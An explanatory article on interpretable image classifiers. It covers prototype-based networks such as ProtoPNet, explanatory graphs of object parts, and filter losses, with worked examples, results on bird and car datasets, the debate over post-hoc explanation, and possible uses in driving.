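# Prototype-based and part-based networks for interpretable image recognition, and their use in driving

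## What it means to trace an image decision to examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of a bird or the model of a car. Accurate classifiers are mostly neural networks. Training on labelled photographs sets a network's millions of adjustable numbers, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network returned a particular label. Prototype-based networks address this problem by comparing pieces of a new photograph with stored pieces of training photographs and adding up the similarities, so a person who doubts the label can look at the pieces that produced it. Part-based methods, which have a related aim, identify the recurring pieces of an object, such as wheels or beaks, to which a network responds. Some of these methods work on networks that were not designed to be explainable.

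### From pixels to class scores

Most of these models start from a convolutional network. A colour photograph of a bird, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel and often 3 by 3, across the photograph. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the pattern in the weights, such as an edge running in one direction. A layer has many kernels, so it produces many numbers at each position, and the next layer repeats the operation on those numbers. Some layers move the window two positions at a time, which halves the height and width. Five halvings reduce both from 224 to 7.

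The result is the feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of numbers at each of its 49 positions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tried vectors of 128, 256 and 512 numbers in *This Looks Like That*. The layers that turn the image into the feature map are called the backbone. A patch is one position in the grid, but the word also refers to the matching region of the photograph, here a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the bird's head is at the upper right of the photograph, a patch at the upper right of the grid will usually represent it.

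An ordinary classifier then typically averages the 49 vectors into one and multiplies that vector by a table of weights with a row for each class. With 200 species this gives 200 class scores, which a final step rescales into probabilities. Anyone can inspect this arithmetic, but the numbers in the vector aren't labeled with what they represent, so a birdwatcher who sees a large weight on the 93rd number can't tell what in the image it refers to.

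### How much of the image one patch depends on

It is tempting to read a patch's vector as a description of its own 32 by 32 square. That would be a mistake, because each layer draws on a little more than the position directly beneath it, and the extra reach accumulates from layer to layer. The region of the input that can affect a given position is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

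$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the kernel in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. A simple network can perform the reduction from 224 to 7 with five layers, each of kernel width 3 and stride 2. The sum is then 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62, and adding 1 gives a receptive field 63 pixels wide. Neighbouring patches are 32 pixels apart, but each depends on a square almost twice that width.

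Real backbones have many more layers. Araujo and colleagues calculated that a patch can depend on a region 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,507 in ResNet-152. In these widely used networks, neighbouring patches are 32 pixels apart. In the running example, the central patch of VGG-16 can therefore depend on about nine-tenths of the photograph. Every patch of ResNet-50, even one in the corner, can depend on all of it, so replacing the branch under the bird's feet may change the vector for its head.

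Some pixels in a unit's receptive field affect its output more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence as the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. Pixels near the centre of the field have many paths to the output and pixels at the edge have few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. For a stack of $n$ similar layers, the influential region grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while the full field grows as $n$. In a network they trained to label urban street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the influential region was about 100 pixels across before training and close to 150 after it.

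This is only partly reassuring. The positions in that street-scene network were 16 pixels apart, so even the influential region was about nine positions wide. The bell curve also describes an average over many inputs, whereas an explanation concerns a single image, where a distant pixel may have more influence.

### Prototypes, parts and exemplars

Case-based reasoning decides a new case by its similarity to old ones, as when a radiologist compares a suspicious shadow with tumours she has seen before. Its simplest form in machine learning is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the stored examples closest to the new one and copies their label. The method works badly on raw pixels, since two photographs of the same sparrow in different poses have few pixel values in common. It works much better on feature maps because training makes the backbone produce similar vectors for objects of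 the same class.

A prototype is a stored vector that the network compares with patches or whole inputs. In the running example, it has as many numbers as one patch, so the network can compute the distance between the two. A formula then converts smaller distances into higher similarity scores. The 49 scores for one prototype form a 7 by 7 activation map, which is enlarged to 224 by 224 and laid over the photograph as a heat map to show where the similarity is greatest.

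A prototype is a list of numbers, which a person can't look at as an image. The person instead sees an exemplar, a training image or patch shown as the basis of the decision (in driving, it may be a recorded situation). Chen and colleagues, whose ProtoPNet most later designs follow, made the link between prototype and exemplar exact by replacing each prototype with the vector of a real training patch.

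A part is a recurring piece of the object, such as a wing bar or a headlight. A prototype need not correspond to a part. It may represent a patch of sky, or half a wing and some foliage, if that helped the network tell the species apart during training.

Tracing a decision to examples means following the calculation backwards from the class score to the similarity scores that make it up, then to the prototypes behind those scores and the exemplars those prototypes belong to. The trace stops at the feature map, so how the backbone came to place two patches close together is as obscure as in any other network.

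### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

This kind of explanation is built into the model, because it consists of the quantities from which the model computes its decision. A post-hoc explanation is added after training and does not change how the model decides. The most common post-hoc explanation for images is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. Methods that recover object parts from an ordinary trained network are also post-hoc.

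Networks with built-in interpretability go by several names. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". It sorts these networks into five families by what their explanations consist of: attributions to input features, transparent functions, named concepts, prototypes or logical rules.

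The best-known case for built-in explanation comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, meaning that it cannot fully reflect what determined the model's decision. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it could replace the model. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, so the user cannot trust any single one.

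Even when two models give the same answers, they can do so for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may have used only those.

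She also objects that many explanations leave out too much. In one of her illustrations, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. Such a map shows where the evidence is but doesn't show why it favours a dog over a flute. A prototype network offers more because it pairs the location with an example of the class.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. Many models can usually fit a finite set of data with nearly equal accuracy, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand. On data from a Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which can require more than 130 inputs. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box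 if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. For images, she concedes that deep networks have a large advantage and that interpretability is much harder to define. There she relies on her own group's prototype networks, which she describes as about as accurate as the networks they came from. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish models whose whole calculation a person can follow from models a person can follow only in part. Prototype networks surely belong to the second group, because their prototype layer sits on top of an opaque backbone. Rudin and her colleagues think advertising can do without interpretability but self-driving cars cannot, because a fault in the vision system might cause a crash that no one could explain.

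*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) raises similar doubts about post-hoc methods. It cites repeated criticism of the faithfulness of importance measures, which include saliency maps, and theoretical work suggesting that faithful ones may be impossible.

The main reply accepts much of this but disputes how much it matters. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out that people rely on human experts even though the experts' accounts of their own judgments often fail to match how they reached them. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps its user. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had saliency maps than when they had only the system's output. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and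 overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, post-hoc explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, which suggests some real understanding of the model.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. They also cite experiments in which explanations increased people's uncritical reliance on a system, and one in which teams did worse with explanations than without. In their favor, however, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that a built-in explanation can't be added to an existing system, so a post-hoc method may be the only option for a model already in use. It also describes a study in two areas of public policy where interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable to people than black boxes.

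The disagreement is largely about what the explanation is for. An imperfect hint can help a radiologist who has time to weigh a second opinion, but an engineer trying to establish why a car did not brake needs the actual cause, and Rudin's standard seems right for that case. Prototype networks may not meet that standard. The similarity score is faithful by construction because it is part of the network's own computation, but the heat map shown to a person can still mislead about which pixels produced the score.

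### Birds and cars

Researchers compare most of these models on two collections of photographs for fine-grained recognition, in which the classes share the same parts and differ in detail. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents one of them, usually called CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, while images of a single species vary greatly with pose and lighting. Each image has a box around the bird, labels for 312 visual attributes and the locations of 15 body parts. Each location is the median of five workers' clicks. The models do not need the part locations for training, but researchers can use them to check whether a supposed head prototype actually matches heads.

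In *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* (2013), Krause, Deng and colleagues gathered the 16,185 images now known as Stanford Cars. Defining the classes was harder than with birds, since manufacturers change their ranges every year and some listed models differ only in the engine. The team merged classes whose sample pictures were nearly identical and kept 197. TensorFlow, a software library, distributes a version with 196 classes, typically defined by make, model and year, with 8,144 images for training and 8,041 for testing. This version includes a box around each car but no part locations, so checking which part of the car a prototype matches takes extra work.

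The early baselines are now only of historical interest, because deep networks soon far exceeded them. Wah and colleagues reached 10.3% accuracy on whole bird photographs, and 17.3% when they supplied the true part locations. Krause and colleagues reached 69.5% on cars. The later figures should be read with caution. Chen and colleagues cropped their bird images to the bounding boxes, which removes much of the background and makes the task easier. Caltech also warns that the bird images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to pretrain many backbones, so a backbone may already have been trained on some of the test images.

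### Where such a model could sit in a driving system

The software of an automated car traditionally has three stages. Perception turns camera and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and the state of traffic lights. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path from that description. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Some systems merge perception and planning in a single network that maps camera images to an action or a path. A driving policy is the model that maps the current situation to a driving action or a planned path, whether or not it works directly from pixels.

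Prototype networks fit naturally into the perception stage of driving, since telling a van from a lorry is the same sort of problem as telling one sparrow species from another. A prototype in the driving policy could also represent a past situation in which the right action was to brake. Such a situation is harder to capture in an image patch than a sparrow's plumage, because the need to brake depends on speeds and distances, and a single frame may show neither.

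## Extracting a graph of object parts from a trained network

Each number in a patch's vector comes from one kernel, which most papers call a filter. The numbers that one filter produces across the whole grid form its channel. In most trained networks, one filter responds to several unrelated things, so a person can't label the channels "beak", "wing" and so on to see which parts of the object the network has found. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a filter whose channel peaks at both the head and the neck of a horse. Other peaks in the same channel may fall on the background.

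Their post-hoc solution builds a second model, the explanatory graph, beside the network. The graph sorts the peaks in each channel into separate part patterns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, describe the same algorithm at greater length and test it against more baselines.

### What the graph contains

A node stands for one part pattern within one filter, such as the peak that filter 93 produces on a horse's head. The filter's other patterns have their own nodes. A node's position in the grid can vary, because the head appears in different places in different photographs. The node has no name until a person looks at the image patches where it scores highest and recognises a head.

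Each layer of the graph corresponds to one convolutional layer of the network. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues used four of the thirteen convolutional layers, each with 512 filters. They used 40 nodes per filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, for a total of 61,440 nodes. Nodes in the upper layers usually represent large parts, such as a face, and nodes in the lower layers usually represent smaller shapes within those parts.

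An edge connects a node to one in the layer above when their patterns appear together, and it records how far apart they usually are. The edges separate parts from noise because, if a peak marks a real part, other filters should respond to neighbouring regions of that part at roughly the same distance in every image, while a peak caused by a patch of grass has no such stable neighbours.

### Predicting a pattern's position from its parents

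Call the upper node of an edge the parent and the lower node the child. Each node $V$ has a usual position $\mu_V$ in the image, which the algorithm learns. Suppose that in one photograph the parent $V'$ turns up at position $\mathbf{p}_{V'}$. The expected position of the child is then

$$\mu_{V'\to V} = \mathbf{p}_{V'} + (\mu_V - \mu_{V'})$$

Only the displacement between the two matters. If a horse's face is 50 pixels lower than usual, the expected position of its ear is 50 pixels lower too. The child's actual position varies around this point as a bell curve, or Gaussian, written $\mathcal{N}$. Each node has $M = 15$ parents, and the algorithm combines their predictions:

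$$P(\mathbf{p}_x \mid V) = \gamma \prod_{V' \in E_V} \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{p}_x \mid \mu_{V'\to V}, \sigma_{V'}^2)^{1/M}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_x$ is the position of a unit $x$ in the filter's channel, $E_V$ is the set of parents, $\sigma_{V'}^2$ is the variance of the prediction from parent $V'$, and $\gamma$ is a normalising constant. The product is again a bell curve, whose centre is the child's usual position moved by a weighted average of its parents' shifts. Parents that predict the child more precisely get more weight. The algorithm then assigns the node to the unit with the highest value of $F(x)\,P(\mathbf{p}_x \mid V)$, where $F(x)$ is the unit's activation strength.

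As an invented example of how this splits up a mixed filter, suppose a filter responds to both the head and the feet of a cat and has one node for each. For simplicity, each node has a single parent and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. The cat in the photograph is drinking, so its face is well below the usual position. The channel has three peaks, with strengths of 0.9 on the head, 0.7 on the feet and 1.0 on a patterned curtain. Positions are in pixels from the left and top edges.

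| | Head node | Feet node |
|---|---|---|
| Usual position | (64, 56) | (112, 200) |
| Parent's shift in this photograph | (−16, +56) | (+8, 0) |
| Expected position | (48, 112) | (120, 200) |
| Nearest peak | (48, 120), strength 0.9 | (120, 192), strength 0.7 |
| Score at that peak | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Ignoring constants, the score is the strength multiplied by $e^{-d^2/(2 \cdot 20^2)}$, where $d$ is the distance between the peak and the expected position. Each node's peak is 8 pixels from its expected position, which reduces the score by only 8%. The curtain peak at (200, 40) is the strongest in the channel, but it is more than 160 pixels from either expected position, so its score is almost zero. Without its parents, the head node would have searched around its usual position, and the true head would have scored 0.004.

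### Learning the graph without part labels

Nobody tells the algorithm that the filter responds to heads and feet. It has the trained network and a set of images, and it looks for the usual positions and the parents that make the observed activations most probable. It treats a strong activation as many dots piled up at one position, and the filter's nodes as clusters that could have produced those dots. For each layer it maximises the likelihood

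$$\prod_{I}\prod_{x}\Big\{\sum_{V} P(V)\,P(\mathbf{p}_x\mid V)\Big\}^{F(x)}$$

over all images $I$ and all units $x$. The sum runs over the nodes of the filter that $x$ belongs to, plus one dummy node, all with the same prior probability $P(V)$. The dummy has the same low probability everywhere, so it absorbs activations that fit no pattern, such as the one on the curtain. Because $F(x)$ is an exponent, strong activations count for more.

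The algorithm works from the top layer down because fitting a node requires its parents' positions. Nodes in the top layer have no parents, so each has a bell curve around its usual position in the frame. In every layer below, the usual positions start at random, and the algorithm alternates between two updates for 20 rounds. The first calculates the probability that each node produced each activation, then moves every node towards the activations it probably produced. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit clusters. The second greedily chooses, for each node, the 15 parents in the layer above that raise the likelihood most.

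In the cat example, whichever node starts nearer the heads accounts for most of the head activations and moves towards them. It then acquires parents on the face, because those predict the position of a head better than parents on the legs do. The other node accounts for the remaining activations, on the feet. A real filter has 20 or 40 nodes, and the likelihood doesn't prevent several of them from settling on the same part.

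The method still needs some labels. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned each classification network to distinguish one kind of animal from background images, and they cropped the photographs to the animal's bounding box. The cropping matters because the top-layer nodes depend on position in the frame. A car can be anywhere in a street scene, so a detector would have to find and crop each car before the graph could be useful.

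### Do the nodes stay on the same part?

The experiments covered 37 animal categories: 30 from ImageNet's detection set, six from the Pascal VOC Part dataset, and one that combined all the birds in CUB-200-2011. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images.

One test on the birds measured location instability. A node that always lands on the shoulder should stay at a steady distance from the head. For each of the 500 highest-scoring nodes, Zhang and colleagues took the 20 images where it scored best and measured its distance from the bird's head, back and tail. They then computed the standard deviation of each distance, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, and averaged the three.

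| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 |

On a 224-pixel image, the VGG-16 figures correspond to about 44 pixels for raw filters and 20 for nodes. Two older methods of finding recurring image patterns scored 0.134 and 0.229.

Some of this gain probably comes from the scoring itself. A node's score is higher for positions close to the expected one, so in cropped photographs it would land in similar places even if it recognised very little. A detector that always outputs the same point, whatever the image, would have been a useful baseline, but none was included. Some independent support comes from human raters, who counted how many of a node's best matches showed the same part and found the nodes more consistent than raw filters.

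Finding a named part is a better test because the prediction can be checked against a person's label. Zhang and colleagues supplied three labelled heads per category. For each head, their program retrieved the graph nodes that scored highly nearby and stored their displacements from the head's centre as a template. In a new image, the positions of those nodes predict where the head is. The result is an And-Or graph, in which a head can match any one of the templates (Or) and each template combines multiple nodes (And). The table gives the average normalised distance between the predicted and true positions, where lower is better.

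| Method | CUB birds | Six VOC animals | Thirty ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or graph on explanatory-graph nodes | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| And-Or graph on patterns mined with the part labels | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| Single filters chosen to match the part | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Linear classifier on VGG-16 features | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Fast R-CNN detector, first tuned on whole objects | 0.413 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

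The graph easily beats the bottom three methods. It has little or no lead over the method in the second row, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from the And-Or graph that both methods share. Even so, patterns found without part labels were at least as good as patterns found with them.

The absolute results are modest. A detection usually counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. By this criterion, the method found 39.1% of heads in the thirty ImageNet categories and 20.3% in the six VOC categories. Fast R-CNN found 31.9% and 15.5%, but it did better than the graph on cows and sheep. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method locates only the centre of a part and does little to estimate its size.

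Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe two related ways to work with few part labels. In one, a program selects the objects that its current And-Or graph fits worst, and a person marks the part or says whether it needs a new template. This method needed between a sixth and a third as many part annotations as Fast R-CNN, with similar or better accuracy. In the other, a person reviews the patterns a program has collected for a part and deletes those that don't belong.

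### Training each filter to respond to one part

The explanatory graph untangles mixed filters after training. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, try to prevent the mixing in the first place. They add a loss, a penalty that training reduces, to each filter in the top convolutional layers. The loss compares the filter's channel with a set of templates. If the channel is an $n \times n$ grid, there is one template for each position $\mu$ where the part might be, with entries

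$$t_{ij} = \tau\cdot\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{\lVert[i,j]-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\,-1\right)$$

The distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. With $\beta = 4$, the value they used, the template is positive where the distance from $\mu$ is less than a quarter of the grid's width and negative farther away. Another template, for channels with no activation, equals $-\tau$ everywhere.

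To measure how well a channel $x$ fits a template $T$, the method multiplies the two grids entry by entry and adds up the products. Taking the exponential and normalising turns this sum into a probability $p(x \mid T)$. The loss for filter $f$ is the negative of the mutual information between channels and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_{T} p(T)\sum_{x} p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

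Mutual information is high when it is clear which template a channel matches. The earlier filter that responds to both a cat's head and its feet fits neither template well, because the activation on each part lies in the negative region of the other part's template. Training lowers the loss by weakening one of the two responses. The filter should also match the all-negative template on images of other animals, which pushes it to specialise in one category.

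The second change is that, at each decision, the network multiplies the channel by the template centred on the strongest peak and sets negative results to zero. The later layers therefore receive a single cleaned-up peak, so the network uses the part response to make its decision.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's most active region overlapped the animal part it matched best. The average over the six VOC animals rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet, an older network. Location instability on the CUB birds fell from 0.137 to 0.076 for VGG-16. Most filters came to respond to heads.

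The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When VGG-16 only had to separate birds from other images, its accuracy on CUB fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, roughly tripling its error rate. When it had to tell the six VOC animals apart, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. The paper's suggested explanation is that clearer filters early in training make the rest of the training easier. Neither task involves telling one bird species from another, so these figures provide little evidence about fine-grained recognition.

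The design's assumptions also limit its use. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states that each image should contain only one target object and that categories should not share parts. Road images violate the first assumption, and sparrows, which all have much the same beak, violate the second. The loss also treats a shape that appears in several places as texture, so the left and right eyes of an animal may need separate filters. A filter that responded to both wheels of a car seen from the side would presumably be penalized. The explanatory graph can be used with residual networks such as ResNet-50, but the experiments with interpretable CNNs left them out because their skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, mix the patterns of different filters.

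### Which parts support a prediction

Even if a filter reliably stands for the head, that doesn't show how much the head contributed to the answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, estimate the contribution for networks trained with the filter loss. For any one image, the layers after the top feature map behave like a linear function, so the class score is approximately

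$$y \approx \sum_d g_d\,x_d + b$$

where $x_d$ is the overall strength of filter $d$, $g_d$ is the rate at which the score changes with that strength, and $b$ is a constant. The contribution of filter $d$ is $g_d x_d$. A person assigns each filter to a named part, and the program adds up the contributions part by part. It might report that one head filter supplied 2.32% of the score and one feet filter 0.72%.

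The weights $g_d$ change from image to image, because the network may recognise a standing bird by its head and a flying one by its wings. The decision tree summarises this variation. It starts with one leaf for each training image of the category, holding that image's weights. The algorithm then repeatedly merges two groups of images into one that shares a single set of weights and may ignore minor filters. It chooses merges that preserve the tree's ability to recognise the category while keeping the number of groups small. The patterns of reasoning become more numerous and more specific further from the root. For VGG-16 on the CUB birds, the second layer of the tree had 5 nodes and the hundredth had 430.

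To explain a new prediction, the program follows the branches whose weights are most similar to those of the new image. A reader can stop at a short, general explanation or continue to a detailed one. The short explanations describe the network poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the filter contributions given by the tree and those in the network, where 1 is a perfect match. For VGG-16 on birds, the overlap was 0.21 in the second layer and 0.37 in the hundredth. The highest second-layer overlap for any network was 0.47. Only the leaves reached 1, because they store the network's own weights.

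The estimates for whole parts were much closer. When the team removed a part's activations and measured the change in the score, the second-layer estimates were off by an average of 1.3% of the score. Perhaps errors in individual filters cancel out when added together. As a classifier, the second layer of the same tree reached 91.5%, compared with 96.5% for the network. The paper describes the tree as only an approximate explanation because the filter loss ties filters to parts only roughly and the nodes leave out minor filters. Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere applies here, although the paper does measure the size of the error.

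### Knowing the parts without knowing the reason

The explanatory graph shows that the network has a pattern for the head and where that pattern appears in a photograph. But the network could have the pattern and make little use of it. Since the graph has no connection to the class score, it can't give even an approximate reason for a decision.

Zhang and Zhu describe a network that was trained to judge whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick but relied partly on features around the eyes, because certain features tend to occur together in the training images. Masking the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the score. A graph extracted from such a network might well contain nodes for the mouth, and a reader would naturally conclude that the network was looking at the lips. Zhang and colleagues also call their graph a rough representation of what the network has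 learned and say that textures remain hard to separate out, so a network that relied on fur or foliage could still yield a graph full of heads and legs.

The graph is more useful to an engineer as an inventory of parts than as an explanation. It works on a network already in use, doesn't reduce its accuracy, and can locate parts usefully with only a handful of labels. But it cannot establish why a network failed to recognise a pedestrian. That would require the network to compute its output from the parts, as the interpretable CNN partly does, and as a prototype network does from its prototypes.

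Most of the follow-up work described here comes from the same group, and its experiments use images of animals rather than roads. The interpretable R-CNN, which Zhang and Zhu also review, is closer to the form needed for road scenes. It puts an And-Or graph inside an object detector, so each detected box comes with a layout of the parts inside it. Training requires no part labels. Part models for partly hidden vehicles, which belong with the work on road scenes, use a similar kind of graph.

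## Training a network that classifies by comparing patches with prototypes

For a network to classify images by comparing them with prototypes, its designers must build the comparison into the network before training, so that the class scores are computed from its results. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, compares patches of the image with prototypes. It developed from a simpler network by the same group at Duke University, which compared whole images and already contained most of ProtoPNet's ideas.

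### Comparing whole images

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) combined an encoder, a decoder and a prototype layer. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to a code of 40 numbers, and the prototype layer stored 15 prototypes, each a vector of the same length as a code. The decoder can therefore turn a prototype into an image too, so a person can see what the network is comparing the input with.

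The prototype layer computes the squared distance from the image's code to each prototype, and a table of learned weights turns these distances into class scores. A large distance means a poor match, so the important weights are negative. If a prototype looks like a 6, an image far from it gets a much lower score for the class "6". In the simplest version, each class has one prototype with a weight of −1, and the image is assigned to the class of the nearest prototype. Learned weights allow classes to share a prototype. For example, one that looked like a 2 had stronger negative weights for 7 and 8, whose shapes it partly resembles, than for 2.

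Training reduces the sum of four terms. Two are standard: the classification error and the error the decoder makes when it reconstructs an image. The other two keep the prototypes interpretable. With $m$ prototypes $\mathbf{p}_j$, $n$ training images $\mathbf{x}_i$ and encoder $f$, they are

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\lVert \mathbf{p}_j - f(\mathbf{x}_i)\rVert^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\lVert f(\mathbf{x}_i) - \mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2$$

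$R_1$ penalises any prototype that is far from every training image. The decoder has only learned to reconstruct real images from their codes, so a prototype far from all of those codes may decode into a meaningless blur. $R_2$ penalises any training image that is far from every prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the whole training set. Searching all the training images at every step would be slow, so the program computes $R_1$ within each random batch.

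Li and colleagues tested what each term does using images of computer-rendered cars. The network had 11 prototypes and classified each image by viewing angle, one of 11 between −75° and 75°. Without $R_1$, the drawn prototypes no longer looked like real cars, with or without $R_2$. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly identical and the set did not represent all the images. With both terms, the drawings looked like cars seen from the different angles. They all had the same average colour because colour is unrelated to the angle.

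The full network classified 93.5% of the car test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for a similar network without the decoder and prototypes. The test set had only 154 images, so the difference is one image. On the digits, the prototype network reached 99.22%, and two comparable networks reached 99.23% and 99.24%. Both tasks are easy, with one centred object on a plain background.

Chen and colleagues report that the design's decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for ordinary photographs, so the person has nothing useful to look at. A whole-image prototype is also too coarse for telling sparrows apart, because it can show that one bird resembles another but not that the resemblance lies in the wing bar.

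### The layers of ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) drops the decoder and shrinks each prototype to the size of one patch. It starts with the convolutional layers of a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34. Two additional 1×1 convolutional layers then convert each patch's vector to the length of a prototype, and the second maps every number to a value between 0 and 1.

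Every prototype belongs to one class from the start. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) reports that the 2019 models had 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species and 1,960 for 196 classes of car, or ten per class. An early version of ProtoPNet did not assign prototypes to classes, and neither had Li and colleagues. In that version, a prototype of a dog's face raised the score for "dog", raised the score for "cat" a little and lowered the score for "bird". Assigning each prototype to one class makes the explanation easier to read, because the prototype is then mainly evidence for that class.

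For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 patches. Where an ordinary convolution multiplies, the prototype layer subtracts the prototype's numbers from the patch's, then squares the differences and adds them up. A formula converts each squared distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The logarithm is the natural one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the patch and the prototype are identical. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives these values:

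| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score is never negative and rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. An exact match scores as much as thirteen matches at a squared distance of 1 combined, so one or two very close matches can dominate a class score.

The network keeps only the highest of a prototype's 49 scores, so a head counts equally wherever it appears in the photograph. But this also discards the number and location of the matches. Two matching wheels score no higher than one, and a head prototype that happens to match a patch near the tail still gets its full score. The explanatory graph of the previous section would reject such a match because the distance to the neighbouring parts is wrong, but ProtoPNet does not check these distances.

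The last layer computes the score of class $k$ as a weighted sum over all prototypes, with no constant term:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\, s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the highest similarity score of prototype $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight between that prototype and class $k$. A softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities.

### A decision worked by hand

Suppose a small ProtoPNet separates two similar species, the clay-coloured sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, using a head prototype and a wing prototype for each. Its feature map has four positions instead of 49 to keep the arithmetic short. In a new photograph, the squared distances from the four patches to the clay-coloured sparrow's head prototype are 3, 1, 0.1 and 2. These give similarity scores of 0.29, 0.69, 2.40 and 0.41, so the network keeps the highest, 2.40, and records that the match is at the third position.

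It does the same for the other three prototypes. Suppose also that, after training, each prototype has a weight close to 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| Clay-coloured wing | 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| Brewer's head | 1 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
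| Brewer's wing | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.0 | 2.40 |

The clay-coloured sparrow gets 2.88 + 2.16 = 5.04 points, and Brewer's sparrow gets 0.76 + 2.40 = 3.16. The network chooses the clay-coloured sparrow, with a probability of 87%.

The explanation is the table, with a picture of the exemplar and the matching part of the new photograph beside each row. The wing matches both species equally well and gives Brewer's sparrow slightly more points. The head determines the result, adding 2.88 points for the clay-coloured sparrow and 0.76 for Brewer's. A birdwatcher who disagrees can examine the head pictures and work out what would have changed the answer. If the squared distance to the clay-coloured head had been 1, that row would have added only 0.83 points, for a total of 2.99, and Brewer's sparrow would have won. However, the sum treats the rows as independent, even though the receptive fields of the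 head and wing patches overlap.

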